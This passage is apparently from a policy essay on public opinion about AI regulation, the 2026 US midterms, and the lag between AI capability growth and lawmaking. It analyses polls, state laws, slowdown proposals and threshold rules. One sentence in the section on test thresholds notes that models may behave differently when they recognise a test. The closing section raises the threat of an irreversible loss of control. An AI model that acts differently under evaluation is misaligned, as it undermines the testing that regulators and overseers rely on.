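The comparisons within the poll are more informative than the 78%. Voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17% when those were the only options. When the alternative to a ban was mandatory standards, support for the ban fell to 21%. Many people who chose the ban in the first question evidently wanted some control over AI more than they wanted AI to stop. Quoting only the first result would greatly exaggerate support for a ban.

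Academic surveys with no obvious stake in the outcome also find support, though it looks weaker when people have to choose between aims. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed respondents pairs of invented regulatory proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Proposals that put safety first won about 56% of the time, and those that put innovation first won about 44%. In some pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the split would be somewhat wider, perhaps around 60 to 40, if every pair had set safety against innovation. The gaps for the other two features were about a quarter as large. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules,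 and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty between the two leading AI powers.

Surveys rarely show whether people's views on AI would change their vote. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) used a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI and found that the vast majority asked what people think, rather than what they feel or do. It also found that people who want AI regulated often have only low to middling trust in governments to do it well. Voters who want regulation but expect the government to handle it badly have less reason to vote for a politician who promises it.

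### AI in the 2026 midterms

Pollsters measured salience better before the American elections of 3 November 2026 by asking voters to compare AI with other issues. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 35% of the 1,119 adults in an AP-NORC survey from 8 to 12 October named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for healthcare and 64% for the war with Iran. Two weeks earlier, 86% of respondents in a Quinnipiac poll had supported independent safety standards for AI even if the standards slowed development. The polls used different samples and questions, but those differences alone cannot explain a gap of about 50 points.

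The same AP-NORC survey asked what Congress should do next. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority, compared with eight in ten for lowering the cost of living. The share for AI laws equals the share who wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration, and it is large for an issue that hardly featured in earlier elections. But respondents could give several issues high priority, and Congress has time for only a few.

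When voters can name only one top issue, few are left to name AI. On election day, about four in ten told the AP Voter Poll that the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and three in ten said the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). The remaining three in ten were split among all other issues, including healthcare and the war.

Data centres had a more visible political effect than AI's abilities. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans were also opposed but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so the issue mattered less to them than party.

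The AI industry's election spending did badly in close races. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections) from the AI and cryptocurrency industries backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. They spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First, an opposing group, which called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation.

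That reading gives the advocates of regulation too much credit. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of the $250 million to the crypto industry, whose largest loss was the $64 million it spent in Ohio. Likely voters also favoured Democratic candidates for the House by 52% to 44% in October, so many of the Republicans whom the industry backed would probably have lost anyway. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) does credit anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. The results could still weaken the industry's influence, because legislators who feared its money have now seen candidates win against it.

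In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, the highest figure for any of 13 issues, while 26% preferred the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. A party could gain by winning the public's trust on AI, but doing so might weaken the support the issue now has from both sides. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, Democrats and Republicans were five points apart on mandatory standards. By September, after Trump had come out against a slowdown, they were more than 20 points apart on how serious AI's risks are and on whether it is developing too fast. Opinions about policy may not have split as sharply as opinions about risk, but greater attention to AI could make a law harder to pass if it also makes AI a partisan issue.

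### The cost of starting late

Suppose that governments start work on a rule when AI reaches the capability C*, and that the rule takes effect L months later. If capability doubles every d months, then by that time it will have reached:

C* · 2^(L/d)

If capability doubles every six months and the delay is 24 months, capability doubles four times before the rule takes effect. AI is then 16 times as capable as the system that prompted the rule. If C* was a time horizon of 10 hours, the horizon has grown to 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The table gives the multiple for METR's three estimates of the doubling time.

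| Delay | Doubling in 196 days | Doubling in 131 days | Doubling in 89 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 3.6 | 6.9 | 17 |
| 24 months | 13 | 48 | 295 |

The formula can also be used to work out when to start on a rule. If AI becomes dangerous in some respect at a horizon of 160 hours, and a rule takes 24 months, work on the rule has to begin when the horizon is 10 hours. An official who makes a level judgment at that point will correctly conclude that the system is not dangerous and put the matter off. A demonstration helps only if it shows something worrying while AI is still far below the dangerous level.

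A 16-fold increase in the time horizon doesn't make AI 16 times as dangerous, because risk depends on more than capability. The danger may hardly change until a model can do some particular thing, such as break into well-defended computers. Defenders also use better AI, and the companies and armies that could do harm with it take time to adopt it. Some risks could even fall during the delay, if software makers use the months to fix the flaws that AI has found.

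Delay harms some rules more than others. A duty to report serious incidents applies to whatever models exist when it takes effect, but a list of forbidden abilities or a safety test designed around last year's chatbots could be out of date by then. Legislators who expect fast progress can limit the damage by writing duties that don't depend on a particular level of AI capability.

### Laws with and without a shock

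Much of the delay in recent AI laws came after legislators had passed them. The table compares four of these laws. The last column shows how much AI's time horizon would grow between the signing of each law and the date the relevant rules apply, if the time horizon doubles every 131 days.

| Law | Signed | Rules apply | Growth in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | June 2024 | August 2025 | 9 times |
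| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1.6 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 7 times |
| Illinois's SB 315, yearly audits | July 2026 | 2028 | about 17 times |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal dealt mostly with uses of AI that already existed, such as facial recognition and software that sorts job applicants, so it is consistent with the idea that lawmakers wait for demonstrations.

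ChatGPT changed the contents of the EU's AI Act. National governments had begun to discuss general-purpose systems before its release, but negotiators worked out most of the final duties for such models during 2023, including extra duties for the most powerful ones. This is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts, because the demonstration affected a bill that was already under way. If the Commission had started from nothing in December 2022, Europe would probably have waited years longer for its rules. Even so, the rules for general-purpose models took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release.

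Later events in Europe look more like Downs's cycle. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk uses, as businesses complained about the burden and governments worried about competitiveness. The institutions the law had created, such as the EU's AI Office, remained.

California's experience fits the theory less well. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Officially, then, he wanted evidence about the trend line. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed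 the bill, and the state's large AI industry gave him other reasons to listen to them.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. No AI disaster had happened in between, but the proposal had changed. Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice after the veto, the new bill dropped the most disputed duties, and Anthropic endorsed it. SB 53 therefore shows that a law can pass without a focusing event if its requirements are light enough, much as governments could restrict CFCs in spray cans before anyone had observed the damage. To get such a law passed, supporters may have to give up the duties that opponents dispute most.

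New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul brought its final version closer to California's law. According to The Paypers, the act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster noted was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. SB 315 became law three months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so the demonstration may have helped. But states often copy and extend one another's laws, and Illinois could draw on both California's and New York's.

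The federal government is the clearest case where demonstrations of AI capability have not led to a law. By December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI, despite four years of public support, Mythos and a series of incidents with AI agents. Public opinion may have helped more to block a law than to pass one. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes Congress as essentially unanimous in defeating a moratorium on state AI laws, after which Trump pursued the same aim by executive order. Opponents of the moratorium only had to agree that states should keep their powers, but to pass a federal law they would have to agree on what it should require.

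The midterms changed the politics stream without any new demonstration of AI capability. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found that large majorities of respondents from both parties favoured a federal AI agency in surveys of 11 competitive states and 28 competitive districts. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so unless he changes his mind, any AI law in the next two years will probably need many Republican votes.

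### The slowdown proposals of 2026

People inside AI companies asked for stronger measures than any of these laws contain. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down later rather than an immediate halt. These employees were better placed than the public to know about both the trend and the latest unreleased models, so the letter can't show which of the two persuaded them.

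Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In November, Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

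A 90-day wait is about one doubling at METR's fastest estimate. That could be long enough for evaluators to test a model, but if the tests go badly, no legislature is likely to write and pass a law in that time. The wait is therefore useful mainly if the government already has the power to block training.

Much of the opposition concerned motives. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford evaluators and audits more easily than a start-up can. The rules could still be good, and a legislature could reduce the problem by exempting small developers, as New York does by applying its main duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. In September, chatbot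 subscribers had also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Companies may therefore need a law, or at least an assurance from regulators, before they can safely slow down together.

The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, made a similar argument to other governments on 30 November. In a speech that his office published as "We need to draw a line in the sand", he warned that AI might soon pass a tipping point and improve itself without human direction. He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks.

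Burnham based his warning on a trend, since no AI had publicly been seen to improve itself without people. But the warning followed a year of striking demonstrations, so it's hard to say that he would have given the same speech without them. His proposal required little of governments, like the 2023 declaration at Bletchley Park. Business Quarter reported that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. If an agreement takes until the end of 2027 and a bill follows a year later, the delay will be longer than the 24 months in the example above.

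### Acting before a demonstration

Governments can shorten the delay by making some decisions before anyone has seen the capability they are worried about. One method is a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, so the rule can apply to a model that doesn't exist yet.

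A fixed computation threshold becomes less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues, estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations can be matched with 10^25 after about 27 months, and a rule with a threshold of 10^26 would not cover the newer model. Legislators can let a regulator adjust the threshold, but the regulator then has to follow the trend closely. Computation is also a poor guide to danger in a specific field, because a small model trained on biology could be riskier than a large one trained on novels.

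A second method ties the rule to test results. A law could require developers to secure a model against theft before releasing it if the model can break into well-defended networks on its own. Such a rule lets people who disagree about the trend agree on a policy. Erdil, who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 20%, should reject a measure that means losing 40 now to avoid losing 100, while Kokotajlo should accept it. If the measure applies only once the danger is real, Erdil's expected gain is 0.2 × (100 − 40), or 12, and both should support it.

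This calculation assumes a perfect test that gives its result in time. If the test instead raises a false alarm in a quarter of the cases where there is no danger, the expected loss from false alarms is 0.8 × 0.25 × 40, or 8, which leaves a gain of only 4. If it does so in half of those cases, the rule does more harm than good by Erdil's estimate.

Real tests are imperfect. Under a rule that took effect at a time horizon of eight hours (480 minutes), Claude Opus 4.5 would be exempt if the regulator used METR's central estimate of 320 minutes, but covered if it used the upper end of the confidence interval, 729 minutes. The law would have to say which figure to use, and that choice decides who bears the risk of a mistake. A 100-hour threshold would have been even harder to apply in the spring of 2026, when METR's tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Models may also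 behave differently when they recognise a test, and a company that tests its own model has a reason not to test it too thoroughly.

Governments can also prepare a law without passing it. Officials could draft emergency powers, agree which agency would use them, and hold hearings on the difficult questions before the matter is urgent. If drafting and negotiation take up 12 of the 24 months in the example, having the text ready cuts the growth in capability during the delay from 16-fold to 4-fold. The 1933 drug bill served this purpose by accident. But legislators have little reason to spend time on a law that nobody is asking for yet, so committees, think tanks and state governments tend to do the work. Supporters of a federal law could now adapt California's law.

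A fourth option is to arrange demonstrations deliberately. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes some results from testing new models. A government could publish such results on fixed dates, in terms that non-specialists understand, and show what a model managed this year that its predecessor couldn't. People who judge AI by its current capabilities would then have up-to-date information. Some privately held knowledge would also reach officials and the public at the same time, which Birkland considered part of what makes an event effective.

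Public tests of AI could lower support for regulation if they showed a useful and obedient system, since Britons who used ChatGPT in 2023 became less inclined to call AI a serious threat. That would be a good result if the system really were safe. Publishing dangerous abilities is also risky, though a tester can report that a model broke into a network without explaining how. Interest could also fade as tests are repeated. American homeowners bought more flood insurance after a flood, but the effect was gone within nine years, and a test that harms nobody is much easier to forget.

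### Bad windows and missing ones

A policy window can produce bad law. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of its provisions resembled proposals that Congress had turned down in the 1990s. Congress could act fast because a text was ready, but legislators had little time to read it. After an AI disaster, the proposals that are ready might include ones that companies wrote to hamper their competitors, or that an intelligence agency has wanted for years.

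Expiry dates are the usual safeguard, but they offer limited protection. Congress had set 16 of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An AI law could instead require a new review of the evidence before renewal, including whether the predicted progress had happened. That would suit both sides of the argument about trend lines, since rules based on a trend would lose their justification if the trend stopped.

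Public pressure may also make it possible to pass laws on a different problem. A legislature could satisfy voters angry about data centres by passing a law on power bills that has no effect on what AI models can do. The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that some people connect the two issues. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety rules. But the rules also included job protections such as retraining, which may have been what appealed to people.

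The most serious difficulty is that the first disaster may be irreversible. Policy windows are useful because society survives the events that open them and can act to prevent similar ones. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the law that followed helped protect people who took new drugs afterwards. If the first unmistakable demonstration that people can lose control of AI is a permanent loss of control, it will be too late to legislate.

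Smaller incidents might give warning of a disaster, as several already have. But if AI capability doubles every six months and a law takes 24 months, the warning has to come at least four doublings before the disaster. A warning two doublings before leaves a year. California needed about that long for SB 53, which its supporters had already weakened to get it passed.
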